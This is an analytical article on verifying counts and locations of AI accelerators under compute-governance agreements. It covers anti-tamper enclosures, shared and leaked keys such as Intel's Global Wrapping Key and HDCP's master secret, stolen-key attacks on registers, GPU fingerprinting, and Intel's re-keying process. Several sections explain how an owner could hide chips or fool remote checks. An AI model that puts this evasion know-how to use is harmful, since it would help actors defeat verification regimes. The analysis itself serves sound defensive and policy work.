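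Products of this kind already exist for small cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne count four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, that have the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard. They know of no public break of these four, although someone broke an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how the protections work, so outsiders have trouble judging them.

An accelerator is much harder to enclose because of its heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without letting tools in. Air cooling needs openings, which a designer might fill with metal foam to leave no straight path through them. With liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to another loop outside.

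Enclosing a whole server or rack would be easier to design but would interfere with repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. An operator who can't open the enclosure would need spare accelerators inside it. A larger enclosure also gives an attacker more surface to search for weaknesses, and a single break-in gives access to more accelerators.

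A physically unclonable function (PUF) removes the need to keep the key in fuses. It measures small, random manufacturing differences and derives the key from them whenever the chip needs it. A PUF can measure the chip's own memory cells, but then it doesn't protect the rest of the chip. It can also measure the enclosure, so that breaking in changes the measurements and destroys the key, even without a battery.

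Either version would defeat an attacker who only images fuses, but the chip still has to use the key. Petrie and Aarne note that the key then passes over wires and through registers, where an attacker could read it with fine probes or a laser. This requires a working chip, so packaging and small features would be more of an obstacle. Deriving the key can also take seconds, which is too slow to catch some attacks, so an enclosure with a PUF may also need active sensors.

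### How secure the designs aim to be

*Memo* (2024), an early flexHEG proposal published on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, said there should be no technically viable way to bypass the checks, even through highly sophisticated tampering, without making the device permanently inoperable. Taken literally, this standard wouldn't protect a count, because someone who images the fuses makes the device inoperable but still gets the key.

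Petrie and Aarne ask for a tamper response that disables the accelerator before anyone can extract its keys. But their overall goal is only to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, with inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers adding to the risk. They think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

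They take a state more seriously than a company for two reasons. A state could put hundreds of specialists to work in secret. It might also help design or manufacture the protections, which could let it introduce a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure that fails against one particular kind of laser attack.

The defences also need more testing. O'Gara and colleagues write that nobody has extensively tested existing anti-tamper techniques on high-performance AI chips. Much of the research concerns smartcards and microcontrollers, which use little power and have simpler packages.

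Even a design that worked would have to be affordable and would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that an acceptable cost increase would be 1% to 2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with strong political support. They estimate that accelerators with built-in protections would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Enclosures that fit around existing accelerators could arrive sooner, but they can't protect a key that someone extracted before the enclosure was installed.

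## How far does one stolen secret reach?

A thief who extracts one secret from a chip may gain a single false identity or millions, depending on the secret. The table ranks the secrets behind an attestation roughly by how many chips each one compromises.

| Stolen secret | Reach | What the thief could forge | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | one chip | attestations from that chip | revoke its certificate, and re-key the chip if its root secret is safe |
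| Batch key | every chip in the batch | attestations from any of them | revoke the key for honest owners too, and re-key every chip |
| Generation-wide key | every chip of that design | anything from nothing to any chip's identity, depending on the key's job | usually new silicon |
| Firmware-signing key | every chip that accepts the key | firmware that those chips run as genuine | a new signing key, and a way to make each chip refuse the old one |
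| Certificate-authority key | all certificates under that authority | certificates for any number of invented chips | revoke the authority and reissue the genuine chips' certificates |
| Manufacturer's database of root secrets | every chip in the database | attestations from any of them, with any firmware version | a second secret that the thief lacks, or new chips |

A secret with wide reach can be easier to replace than one with narrower reach. A thief with a certificate-authority key can certify chips that don't exist. But certificates are only data, so the manufacturer can use a new key to sign replacements for the public keys in its production records, and the genuine chips keep their old keys. If the thief has the root authority's key, every verifier must also replace its copy of the root certificate. A secret built into the silicon may affect fewer chips but be impossible to change.

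A thief with a firmware-signing key still has to install forged firmware on each chip to steal its identity, and which secrets that firmware can read depends on the chip's design. On AMD's Milan processors, forged firmware could carry the highest version number and so receive the top of the hash chain. On an H100, altered firmware should produce a different Attestation Key, but forged firmware on the SEC2 processor could probably read the Device Identity Key, which can certify any Attestation Key.

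Keys shared by a whole chip generation vary most in what a thief can do with them. If the chips sign with such a key, a thief can imitate any of them. The boot-code secret that all Milan chips share only helped attackers run their own code. Intel's Global Wrapping Key encrypts other keys, so it's useful only in combination with something else.

### A key in the wiring

Intel has published little about the Global Wrapping Key. *Secure Processors Part II* (Costan, Lebedev and Devadas, 2017) infers the key's role from Intel's patents, which may not match the processors Intel shipped.

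Costan and colleagues report that Chipworks, a company that analysed chips by taking them apart, quoted $50,000 to $250,000 for reading all the fuses in an Intel i5 processor. Intel therefore encrypts some secrets before burning them in. If $s_i$ is a root secret of chip $i$ and $G$ is the Global Wrapping Key, the fuses contain

$$c_i = \mathrm{AES}_G(s_i)$$

and the chip uses $G$ to recover $s_i$. This also protects the secret on its way to the chip in the factory.

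$G$ is a 128-bit key built into the processor's wiring, where each bit is a connection to either a high or a low voltage. Chipmakers print the wiring with a set of masks, which work a bit like photographic negatives, so every chip made with the same masks has the same $G$. The design relies on this wiring being too fine for anyone to read cheaply, although one of Intel's patents describes reverse-engineering of the key as a concern.

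A thief needs both $c_i$ and $G$ to imitate chip $i$. Decrypting $c_i$ with $G$ gives the chip's root secret, from which the thief can derive its certification key for any firmware version. To imitate chip $j$ as well, the thief can reuse $G$ but must read $c_j$ from chip $j$.

### From the encrypted keys to the wrapping key

On 26 August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the Russian company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted an SGX Root Provisioning Key, which Intel's 2021 paper calls the Provisioning Root Key. He said he had also compromised the Root Sealing Key, which protects data that enclaves store on disk. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that he took the key from a low-cost Celeron that Intel had discontinued several years earlier, and that he had spent about seven years trying to get into the protected areas of Intel's processors.

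Intel (2024) replied three days later that Ermolov had physical access to the machine, that it lacked the latest security updates, and that its maker had not configured it properly. Intel also pointed out that the key was still encrypted. Even if someone broke the encryption, the key would apply only to that one system.

According to CyberMaterial, Ermolov agreed that the Root Provisioning Key was encrypted but was optimistic about decrypting it. He noted that all chips of the same microarchitecture share the wrapping key that encrypts it, so anyone who obtained the wrapping key could potentially decrypt the Root Provisioning Key of any of those chips.

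In *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, Lauverjat analysed the claim for Mithril Security, which had built a product on SGX. He concluded that nobody needed to do anything, since the encrypted keys were useless to an attacker. He also warned that no update could help once someone had copied the encrypted keys. The attestations of the affected processors now depended on the wrapping key staying secret. He thought an attacker was more likely to get that key through a software flaw than by reading the wiring.

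On 31 March 2026, 19 months after his first claim, Ermolov posted that he had also obtained the Global Wrapping Key, from a Gemini Lake machine. Gemini Lake is a family of low-end Celeron and Pentium processors. Of the affected families, only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, support SGX.

Intel (2026) responded on 8 April, again stressing physical access, missing updates and poor configuration. It called the result an extension of earlier research that relied on vulnerabilities Intel had already mitigated, some dating back to 2017. But it described the Global Wrapping Key as the key that decrypts the device-specific SGX key, which agrees with Ermolov's account of why the wrapping key matters. Intel said the issue doesn't affect TDX or any other processor family.

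In an advisory that it revised the same day, Intel (2022) instead describes the claim as the extraction of a device-specific key, which would compromise one chip rather than a family. The announcement is probably the accurate version, since it quotes Ermolov directly and the advisory itself describes the vulnerability as the use of a default cryptographic key in the hardware. Intel hasn't explicitly confirmed that the extracted key is genuine, but it credited Ermolov with the research and gave the issue a CVE number, which it refused to do for WireTap.

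The advisory rates the severity as medium, with a score of 5.8 or 6.6 out of 10 depending on the version of the scoring system. The scores reflect how hard the attack is and what it does to the system, but not how many chips share the key. Intel plans no mitigation beyond its existing advice to install updates, finish the manufacturing steps that lock the firmware, and keep unauthorised people away from the machine.

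Lauverjat had expected Intel to revoke the affected processors if anyone broke their attestation completely. So far Intel has announced only "informational changes" to its certification service, which now refers to the advisory for one of the two affected processor versions. Perhaps Intel doesn't regard the attestation as completely broken, because an attacker still has to read the encrypted secrets from each chip.

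That remaining step offers less protection than it did in 2024. Anyone who had already copied a chip's encrypted root keys can decrypt them once they have $G$, even if the chip's owner has since installed every update. An owner who wants to extract a key can also look for a badly configured machine or pay someone to image the fuses.

It is not entirely clear how many chips share $G$. According to the patents, it is the same in every processor of one stepping (one revision of a design), whereas Ermolov described it as shared across a whole microarchitecture. Intel lists both Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh as affected.

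The evidence is firmer for a similar key in the same chips. A small management processor, separate from the main cores, has its own secrets in the fuses and its own key to encrypt them. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, from March 2025, found that this key is the same in all Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh chips. The researchers had to extract it from only one chip, and they published it.

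To use that published key, an attacker must still read each chip's encrypted fuses. Intel's *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) repeats that updated and properly configured systems are not susceptible. The researchers say that software patches cannot help once someone has both the fuse contents and the shared key, as with AMD's root seed. These statements are compatible because Intel's is about preventing the theft and the researchers' is about what happens afterwards.

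### Different keys that are not independent

A manufacturer can give every device a different key and still lose all the keys when someone steals a few. This was true of High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), an Intel scheme that encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen.

In the original version of HDCP, every device has a public 40-bit identifier with exactly 20 ones, and a secret list of 40 numbers. When a player and a television connect, they exchange identifiers. Each device then adds the numbers in its own list at the positions where the other's identifier has a one. Both arrive at the same total, which they use as a shared secret.

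The totals match because the licensing authority computes every device's list from one master secret, a symmetric 40-by-40 table of numbers $M$. A device with identifier $a$ gets the list

$$k_a = Ma \bmod 2^{56}$$

and a device with identifier $b$ gets $k_b = Mb \bmod 2^{56}$. The player computes $b^{T}k_a = b^{T}Ma$, and the television computes $a^{T}k_b = a^{T}Mb$. These are equal because $M$ is symmetric.

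The formula is linear, so if one identifier is a sum or difference of others, its key is the same sum or difference of their keys. Suppose identifiers had only four bits, two of them ones. Then

$$1100 + 0011 - 0110 = 1001$$

where each digit is added or subtracted separately. A thief with the keys for the three identifiers on the left can compute the key for 1001 without ever having seen that device. With 40-bit identifiers, the keys of about 40 suitably different devices are enough to compute the key for every valid identifier. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues described this attack in 2001.

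In September 2010, someone anonymously published what appeared to be the master secret, and Intel confirmed that it worked. The public never learned whether the source had combined keys from devices or taken the secret from the authority.

HDCP revoked keys by distributing lists of banned identifiers. This could handle a single stolen key but not the loss of the master secret, because a thief who had it could always compute a key for another identifier. The thief could also choose the identifier of an ordinary customer's television, and banning it would cut off the customer.

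Accelerators that sign with randomly generated private keys don't have this weakness, since stealing 40 keys reveals nothing about the 41st. But a verifier can't tell from the public keys how the manufacturer generated the private ones. A manufacturer might derive each device's key from a master secret and the chip's serial number to avoid storing millions of secrets. If it used a one-way function, stolen device keys would not reveal the master secret, but anyone who stole the master secret could compute all the keys. A counting regime would therefore need to examine how the factory generates keys as well as how the chips store them.

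### The price of ten thousand identities

Let $F$ be the one-off cost of developing an attack, and $v$ the cost of carrying it out on each chip, including labour, machine time and ruined chips. A thief who wants $m$ identities pays $F + mv$ if every chip has an independent key, but only $F + v$ if one shared secret is enough to forge them all.

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that $F$ is $5 million and $m$ is 10,000.

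| What the thief must steal | Cost per extraction, $v$ | Total cost | Cost per identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared secret | $5,000 | $5.005 million | about $500 |
| 40 keys related as in HDCP | $5,000 | $5.2 million | $520 |
| 10,000 independent keys, through a firmware flaw | $10 | $5.1 million | $510 |
| 10,000 independent keys, by a physical attack | $5,000 | $55 million | $5,500 |
| 10,000 independent keys, at Chipworks' lowest quote | $50,000 | $505 million | $50,500 |

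With the same $v$ of $5,000, independent keys make the theft about 11 times as expensive as a shared secret does. This protection holds only if each extraction is expensive. If a firmware flaw lets an attacker collect keys for $10 each, stealing independent keys costs hardly more than stealing a shared secret.

The Chipworks quote probably overstates the cost of a bulk operation, because it was for a single job, and a laboratory that reads thousands of identical chips would get faster. But the quote leaves out the price of any accelerator that the attack destroys.

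A shared secret gives a thief 10,000 identities only if the scheme tells chips apart by something the thief can look up or invent, such as a serial number signed with the shared key. If a chip's identity also depends on a secret in its own fuses, as with Intel's wrapped keys, the thief must still pay $v$ for each chip.

Wrapping therefore adds mainly to the one-off cost. Suppose the wrapping key costs another $10 million to extract. A single identity then costs about $15 million instead of $5 million, while 10,000 identities obtained by physical attack cost $65 million instead of $55 million, an increase of 18%. Wrapping is a better defence against small-scale thieves than against a government that wants to hide thousands of accelerators, and it protects against neither once somebody publishes the key.

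### Why manufacturers still share keys

This is partly because a mask prints the same wiring on every chip, so a key in the wiring adds almost no cost per chip but has to be the same in all of them. To give each chip its own secret, the factory must generate the secret, burn it into that chip, and keep track of any certificate that goes with it.

Shared keys also simplify distribution. If all its chips have the same decryption key, a manufacturer can send the same encrypted firmware file to every customer. HDCP's related keys let any two devices agree on a secret without contacting a server. The calculation used only addition, which suited cheap electronics. Batch keys can also protect privacy, which is why Android phones used them for attestation. A website can check that a phone is genuine without learning which phone it is, but a counting regime needs to know which device it is checking.

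Intel's wrapping key makes sense as an extra layer. Without it, anyone who could read a chip's fuses would immediately have its root secrets. Using a shared key makes that attack harder until the key leaks and does no harm after that, provided nobody relies on it to make up for fuses that are easy to read. Some of Intel's later patents describe a further layer, in which the factory encrypts each chip's secrets with a key that only that chip can generate, using a physically unclonable function, so an attacker would have to compromise two stages of manufacturing. Costan and colleagues doubt that Intel shipped this design, because deriving the root keys directly from the unclonable function would have been more secure.

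### The manufacturer's copy

Independent keys and strong fuses don't help if a thief can get the secrets from the manufacturer. A thief with a stolen database would spend nothing more per chip, ruin no accelerators and leave no marks on any hardware. Signatures forged with these secrets would match genuine certificates for real chips, so verifiers would have no reason to reject them.

Intel handles its two SGX root secrets differently. According to heise online, older SGX documentation says that Intel keeps a copy of each processor's Root Provisioning Key in a protected data centre, inside a hardware security module (a hardened device for holding keys). The copy lets Intel certify a processor's new key after a security update without contacting the machine.

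Intel doesn't need a copy of the Root Sealing Key, which only protects data stored on the machine. Intel says it generates these keys at random, burns them into the processors and then removes all traces of them from its systems. This implies that those systems hold each key at least briefly. Outsiders have to trust that Intel deletes every copy, because no test of the finished processor could reveal a remaining one.

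A hardware security module makes it harder for a hacker to copy the database, but somebody must be authorised to use the module. An insider could abuse that access, or the manufacturer's home government could demand it. This is a particular problem for an agreement between rival states, because a state that can obtain every accelerator's root secrets can impersonate any chip in the register, including chips in the other state's data centres. The other state can't check whether this has happened.

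A chip could instead generate its own private key and give the factory only the public key to certify. The manufacturer would then hold no chips' private keys that could be stolen, but it could no longer compute a replacement by itself if a flaw compromised a key. Each chip would have to take part in replacing its key, and the manufacturer would need a way to recognise the chip without relying on the compromised one.

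## What does a stolen key do to a count of chips?

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that a register of chips record each chip's unique identifier (such as a serial number), the company that bought it, and its country or site. To count chips remotely, an inspectorate would challenge every identity in the register and add up the valid answers.

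The table shows what the inspectorate can still conclude from a valid answer, depending on which key was stolen. An issuing key is the certificate-authority key a manufacturer uses to certify its chips' device keys.

| Stolen key | Is the chip where the answer comes from? | Is there a real chip with this identity? | Is the required firmware running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device key | unknown for that chip | yes | unknown for that chip |
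| An issuing key | yes, if the inspectorate recorded the chip's public key before the theft | yes, on the same condition | yes, on the same condition |
| A firmware-signing key | yes, unless forged firmware can copy the device key | yes | unknown for every chip that accepts the key |

Stealing one device key affects only one entry in the count, but an ordinary server could hold thousands of copied keys and respond in place of all the chips they came from.

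Besides inventing chips, an owner with an issuing key could certify a new key under a real chip's serial number, move the chip, and use the new key to answer checks in its place, all without attacking the chip. The inspectorate can prevent this by recording chips' public keys at the factory, since a newly forged key would not be in the record. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from Flashbots, a company that works on the Ethereum network, describes attestation services that already check signatures against a database of public keys collected during manufacture.

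The company that fabricates the chips may have another useful record. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* discusses identifiers that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC burns into each chip's fuses. An inspectorate could reject any identity that isn't in TSMC's records. A thief could still use the identifier of a real chip that its owner had scrapped or never registered, so the records would limit the number of invented chips but not eliminate them.

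Stealing a firmware-signing key undermines whatever the firmware reports about the chips, such as how many hours each has run, but it doesn't change how many chips exist or where they are. A flaw in the signature check, like the one in AMD's microcode loading, can undermine those reports without a theft.

One safeguard is a transparency log, a public list of firmware releases that nobody can secretly change. If the verifier accepts only firmware on the list, a thief has to publish the forged version before using it. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out that such a log stops an operator from hiding a malicious build, but doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the build. The log also works only if the chip accurately measures the firmware before running it.

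### 2,000 missing chips

Suppose a regime has registered 100,000 accelerators. One owner copies the keys of 2,000 of them, moves those chips to another country, and leaves the copied keys on a server at the declared site. The inspectorate receives valid responses to its challenges for all 100,000 identities, but only 98,000 chips are at their declared sites.

Repeating the count doesn't help, because the same 2,000 wrong answers come back every time, whereas random errors would tend to average out over many rounds. The 100,000 is still an upper limit on how many registered chips are in place, provided nobody has invented identities.

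The owner could not have got these keys by imaging the fuses, because that destroys the chip. If the owner had imaged them, the register would wrongly include accelerators that no longer exist, but the owner would have no working chips to hide. To move a working accelerator and leave its identity behind, the owner needs a firmware flaw, a fault attack that leaves the chip working, or access to the manufacturer's copy of the secrets.

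Suppose the inspectorate then learns that someone has been copying keys from a batch of 10,000 chips, which includes all the missing ones, but it can't tell which keys were copied. If it has the whole batch revoked, the remote count falls to 90,000. The count was 2,000 too high and is now 8,000 too low, because it leaves out 8,000 chips whose owners did nothing wrong.

In general, if $M$ chips are missing and the inspectorate revokes a batch of $B$ that includes all of them, the count goes from $M$ too high to $B - M$ too low. This makes the total more accurate only if

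$$B < 2M$$

which in the example means revoking fewer than 4,000 chips. The lower figure is still useful as a minimum. If all the thefts were in that batch, between 90,000 and 100,000 registered chips are in place, and the inspectorate could publish that range and list the 10,000 as unconfirmed instead of deleting them. Revocation alone would not stop the 2,000 missing chips from working.

Strict location checks can also exclude honest owners. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a prohibited location if it answers too slowly to rule that out. But after trying this kind of calculation on real network delays, IAPS thought that a rule based on the speed of light in a vacuum might fail to confirm nearby devices more than half the time. In the example, that could put over 50,000 honest chips under suspicion. Calibrating the rule to real networks would reduce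 the number somewhat.

### Signs of a copied key

The most obvious sign is one identity answering from two places. Suppose two servers a distance $D$ apart challenge the same identity at the same moment and receive answers after delays of $\Delta t_1$ and $\Delta t_2$. No single chip can have sent both answers if

$$\frac{c}{2}(\Delta t_1 + \Delta t_2) < D$$

For example, Frankfurt and Singapore are about 10,000 kilometres apart. If a server in each city gets an answer within 20 milliseconds, each answer came from at most 3,000 kilometres away, so at least two devices hold the key.

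This works only if both devices answer, and an owner who has moved a chip can keep it from answering. *Personal Marks and Community Certificates* (2011), a paper about detecting copied smartphones, assumes that the thief switches the copy on only when it is needed. The accelerator's owner would instead keep the original silent, so only the copy would answer and the register would never receive a duplicate. Signed counters like those in login keys would fail for the same reason.

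A duplicate might still appear if the moved chip had to prove its identity to someone else, such as a customer who wanted confidential computing and checked the chip through the manufacturer's attestation service. The inspectorate could notice the duplicate if it had access to the service's logs, but an owner who wanted to stay hidden would probably avoid such customers.

Response times may reveal that the owner is using a copied key. IAPS suggests recording how long each chip normally takes to answer and investigating sudden changes, though new cabling or different internet routing can also cause them. If the copied key stays in the same building, there may be no noticeable change. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, says pings locate a chip to within about 50 miles, so a copy anywhere in that area could appear to be in the right place.

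The inspectorate might also find stolen keys online. It could confirm a key by signing a test message with it and checking the signature against the public keys in the register. Mobile networks block stolen phones by listing their identification numbers, but someone must first report the theft. An owner who copied keys to hide accelerators would not report the keys or have any reason to let them circulate.

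### Testing the hardware behind the key

A server with a copied key can produce an accelerator's signatures but can't match its computing speed. An inspectorate could therefore send a demanding calculation along with the signing challenge. It would have to test many identities at once, because otherwise one real accelerator could do the calculation for each of them in turn.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a test that could also identify a GPU's model. It measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to reach different parts of its memory. On Nvidia's B200, which has two dies in one package, the 148 units split into two groups of 74, and reaching memory on the other die took about 30 extra clock cycles. The units on an H200 split into two groups of 66, and those on an older V100 showed no split.

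Alpay and Alpay also used these timings as a fingerprint for individual GPUs. One GPU's timings barely changed during six hours at full load, and the software always distinguished it from a second GPU. But the second GPU was a different product, so this is little evidence that timings can tell thousands of H200s apart. They cite earlier work for that. They acknowledge that whoever controls the machine can refuse to run the test or cut the power.

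An owner could also measure a fixed fingerprint once, move the chip, and keep sending the recording. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to prevent this by making the fingerprint depend on a random number, called a seed, that changes with each challenge. Their program makes many parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it depends on small manufacturing differences and on the seed. Before a chip is sold, someone runs the program with many secret seeds and records the results. The inspectorate later uses each seed once.

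They tested this on 24 rented H200s. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. With so few GPUs, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure extends down to 98.5%. An error rate of 1.5% among 100,000 chips would mean 1,500 mistakes, not many fewer than the 2,000 missing chips in the example. Distinguishing 100,000 GPUs is also harder than distinguishing 24, so the inspectorate would probably need more runs per chip.

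Recording the fingerprints would also take time. The experiment registered a GPU with eight runs per seed, each lasting about 2.9 seconds. At that rate, recording fingerprints for a new seed for every day of a chip's three-year life would take about seven hours per chip. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether the fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts or changes in temperature.

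The length of each run is a bigger problem for locating the chip. If the owner can make a 2.9-second calculation finish 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the GPU, they save 29 milliseconds. A signal could travel up to 4,350 kilometres and back in that time, so the moved chip could run the test itself from another country and still answer on schedule. Tee and Happel recognise this risk and the risk that someone could simulate a GPU well enough to predict its fingerprint. They propose developing several different tests so that an owner can't be sure of having defeated them all.

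### Keys copied before installation

A signature doesn't show when someone copied the key that made it. After TEE.fail, a user named Elod pointed out in a post on Intel's support forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, that someone could take a processor's certification key months or years before the processor is installed and use the key later. Second-hand processors are an obvious example. Elod asked whether physically auditing the machine, then locking and sealing it, could ensure that nobody had taken the key beforehand, but the post had no replies.

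An audit and a seal would only make later copying harder. If an inspector seals a rack in June, a key that someone copied in March still works. New accelerators aren't necessarily safe either. Flashbots estimates that up to ten parties may have access to a chip between manufacture and deployment. The register can list the chip's owners, but shippers, assemblers and repair companies may also have handled it.

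This makes it difficult to correct past counts. Suppose the inspectorate has counted 100,000 chips every month for three years and then discovers the 2,000 copied keys. It can't tell from the signatures whether the chips left last week or soon after delivery. A chip can't have left before an inspector last saw it, but someone may have copied its key long before that. Without inspectors' visits, all 36 monthly counts are in doubt.

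### Chips outside the register

An unregistered chip can be hidden without a stolen key, because no one will send it a challenge. Suppose there are 5,000 unregistered accelerators in addition to the 100,000 in the example. Then 7,000 accelerators are outside the declared sites, and keys that nobody could copy would help to find only 2,000 of them.

The unregistered share could be large at first. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes AI chips as easy to smuggle and says there was no way to know a chip's location or owner after export. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says millions of relevant chips already existed and its authors knew of no central tracking. New chips are easier to register because they come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

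A licensing scheme that stopped chips from working without a licence would make unregistered chips harder to use. Copying a key wouldn't get around this, because each chip would compare the licence with its own identifier. The owner would have to disable the check or change the identifier, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) says the identifier should be very difficult to modify.

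How much a stolen key matters also depends on how the regime counts chips. Location pings depend entirely on keys. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says they have already worked in a demonstration on H100s. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the March 2026 version of the US bill as letting the Commerce Department choose between pings and on-site audits. If the department chose audits and the auditors counted accelerators in the racks rather than relying on signatures, stolen keys would not affect the count.

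## How does Intel re-key processors after a security flaw?

If someone has been copying keys from a batch of chips, revoking the whole batch also excludes the honest owners, unless their chips can get new keys. Intel provides new keys through TCB recovery, which re-keys every processor that has a particular flaw, whether or not anyone has attacked it, so nobody has to work out which keys a thief has copied. Intel began recovery number 21 in February 2026. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that run TDX servers, gives a target of two recoveries a year.

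### From version 4 to version 5

A processor's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) depends on the security version numbers (SVNs) of several components, but a single version number $v$ is enough to show the idea:

$$k_v = \mathrm{KDF}(s, v)$$

Here $s$ is the root secret, which Intel has a copy of, and $k_v$ is the PCK for version $v$. Anati (2016), an Intel engineer, explains in *TEE* that newer firmware can derive the keys of older versions, which it needs to open data saved before an update, but older firmware can't derive newer versions' keys. AMD wanted the same property from its hash chain.

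Suppose a server's processor is at version 4 and its operator has a certificate for $k_4$. A verifier assesses version 4 by looking it up in Intel's reference data (which Intel calls "verification collateral"), a signed list of which versions are current. For now, the list rates version 4 as UpToDate.

In January, a researcher privately tells Intel about a flaw that lets an operating system read an enclave's memory, as Foreshadow did. Anyone else who knows about the flaw can copy $k_4$ from the server, and the verifier still gets the status UpToDate.

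Intel writes new microcode that closes the leak and raises the security version number (SVN) to 5. (If the flaw were in one of Intel's own enclaves, Intel would fix the enclave and raise the enclave's SVN instead.) In August, Intel discloses the flaw, releases the microcode, offers certificates for the new keys, and publishes reference data that lists version 4 as OutOfDate. Nothing has changed on the server, but a verifier who fetches the new data now sees OutOfDate.

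In October, the operator installs the update and restarts the server, and the processor can now derive $k_5$. The server keeps presenting its old certificate, so the verifier still sees version 4. Once the operator fetches the new certificate, the verifier sees version 5 and the status UpToDate.

A thief who copied $k_4$ can't compute $k_5$ from it. However, the recovery doesn't revoke the certificate for $k_4$, so the thief can continue to sign as version 4. To a verifier, the thief looks the same as an owner who hasn't installed the update. The stolen key therefore works until the verifier stops accepting version 4, and Intel lets verifiers choose when to do that. They can request the new reference data on the day of disclosure, or receive it by default 12 months later.

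| Event | Server, newest data | Server, default data | Thief with $k_4$, newest data | Thief with $k_4$, default data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: Intel learns of the flaw | UpToDate | UpToDate | UpToDate | UpToDate |
| August: Intel discloses it | OutOfDate | UpToDate | OutOfDate | UpToDate |
| October: the operator updates the server and its certificate | UpToDate | UpToDate | OutOfDate | UpToDate |
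| The next August: the default data changes | UpToDate | UpToDate | OutOfDate | OutOfDate |

Intel warns that even a fully patched machine may not get the rating UpToDate. It may get ConfigurationNeeded, for instance because its owner has left on hyper-threading, a feature that lets two programs share one core. It may also get SWHardeningNeeded, which means that the software inside the enclave needs its own fix. Intel's data can't show whether the enclave has that fix.

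### Who has to act

Intel, the motherboard maker, the operator and the verifier must all act before the example server's new key is accepted.

The motherboard maker is involved because SGX assumes the operating system may be hostile, so Intel didn't want to rely on it for security updates. On the older desktop and laptop platforms, the processor derives its attestation keys before the operating system starts. Microcode that the operating system loads later can close a leak, but it comes too late to raise the SVN. The update has to be in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, and the board maker has to test and release a new BIOS for each product.

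van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, the paper behind the SGX.Fail website, measured how long this took. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, HP, Lenovo, MSI and Gigabyte, and extracted about 173,000 microcode updates. About 5,300 of these were the first fix on a particular product for one of six SGX flaws. HP was the fastest maker, with a median delay of 25 days after disclosure, and Lenovo was the slowest, with 125 days. The median maker took 52 days. These figures are optimistic, because they leave out products that never got a fix.

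Microsoft distributed the same microcode through Windows. It did so within a week for three of the six flaws, but its slowest updates took 83 days. None of these Windows updates improved a machine's attestation status, for the reason above.

Intel has since made this easier on servers. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, some fixes no longer need a new BIOS. Instead, the operating system loads the microcode, the operator shuts down every enclave, a special instruction raises the SVN, and the enclaves start again. Other fixes still need a BIOS update, including recovery 20 on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons.

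The operator then has to install the update on every server, which often means moving customers' work to other servers and restarting. If the update changed the BIOS, each server also has to register with Intel again. The operator then has to fetch the new certificates. Most operators keep a local copy of the reference data, which they have to refresh too. Intel requires local copies for commercial use so that its own service doesn't get too many requests.

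The verifier only has to download the new reference data and decide what to do about machines that are behind.

### How old the reference data can be

Intel's reference data normally expires 30 days after download, but the expiry date shows only that the file is recent. Intel keeps issuing new files with old contents, so under the default setting, a file that a verifier downloaded this morning can leave out a flaw that Intel disclosed 11 months ago.

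Intel gives users a grace period to update before it marks unpatched machines as out of date. If it marked them on the day of disclosure, a service that required UpToDate would suddenly lose most of its users. In guidance from August 2023, Intel put the grace period at about six to eight weeks, roughly the time that the median board maker took.

It then became much longer. Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, a blog post for the security company Fortanix, reports that Intel kept the old data valid for up to six months after its recovery of 12 March 2024, and for 12 months after that of 12 November 2024. The six-month figure rests on Beekman's account. Intel itself confirms 12 months as its policy, as the forum moderator Scott_R_Intel explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, and has applied it to every recovery since:

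| Recovery | New data available on request | New data becomes the default |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

A verifier who uses the default data in late 2026 therefore gets recovery 20, whose flaws have been public since August 2025.

Because the recoveries overlap, several versions of the data are valid at once, all signed by Intel. Beekman points out that a verifier who checked only the signature couldn't tell these versions apart. The verifier might get the data from the operator, who could pass on the oldest valid version and put off installing updates for a year without the customer noticing. Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024. In April 2025 Intel began to publish a signed list of the recovery numbers, so a verifier can now insist on data from recovery 21, for example,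 but only if the verifier's software checks the number.

Verifiers can also be more lenient than Intel's default. Intel's software for checking attestations lets them accept expired data. Intel's own verification service, Trust Authority, applies new data immediately, but one sample policy in its documentation accepts an out-of-date machine for seven months after the date Intel assigns to the machine's version.

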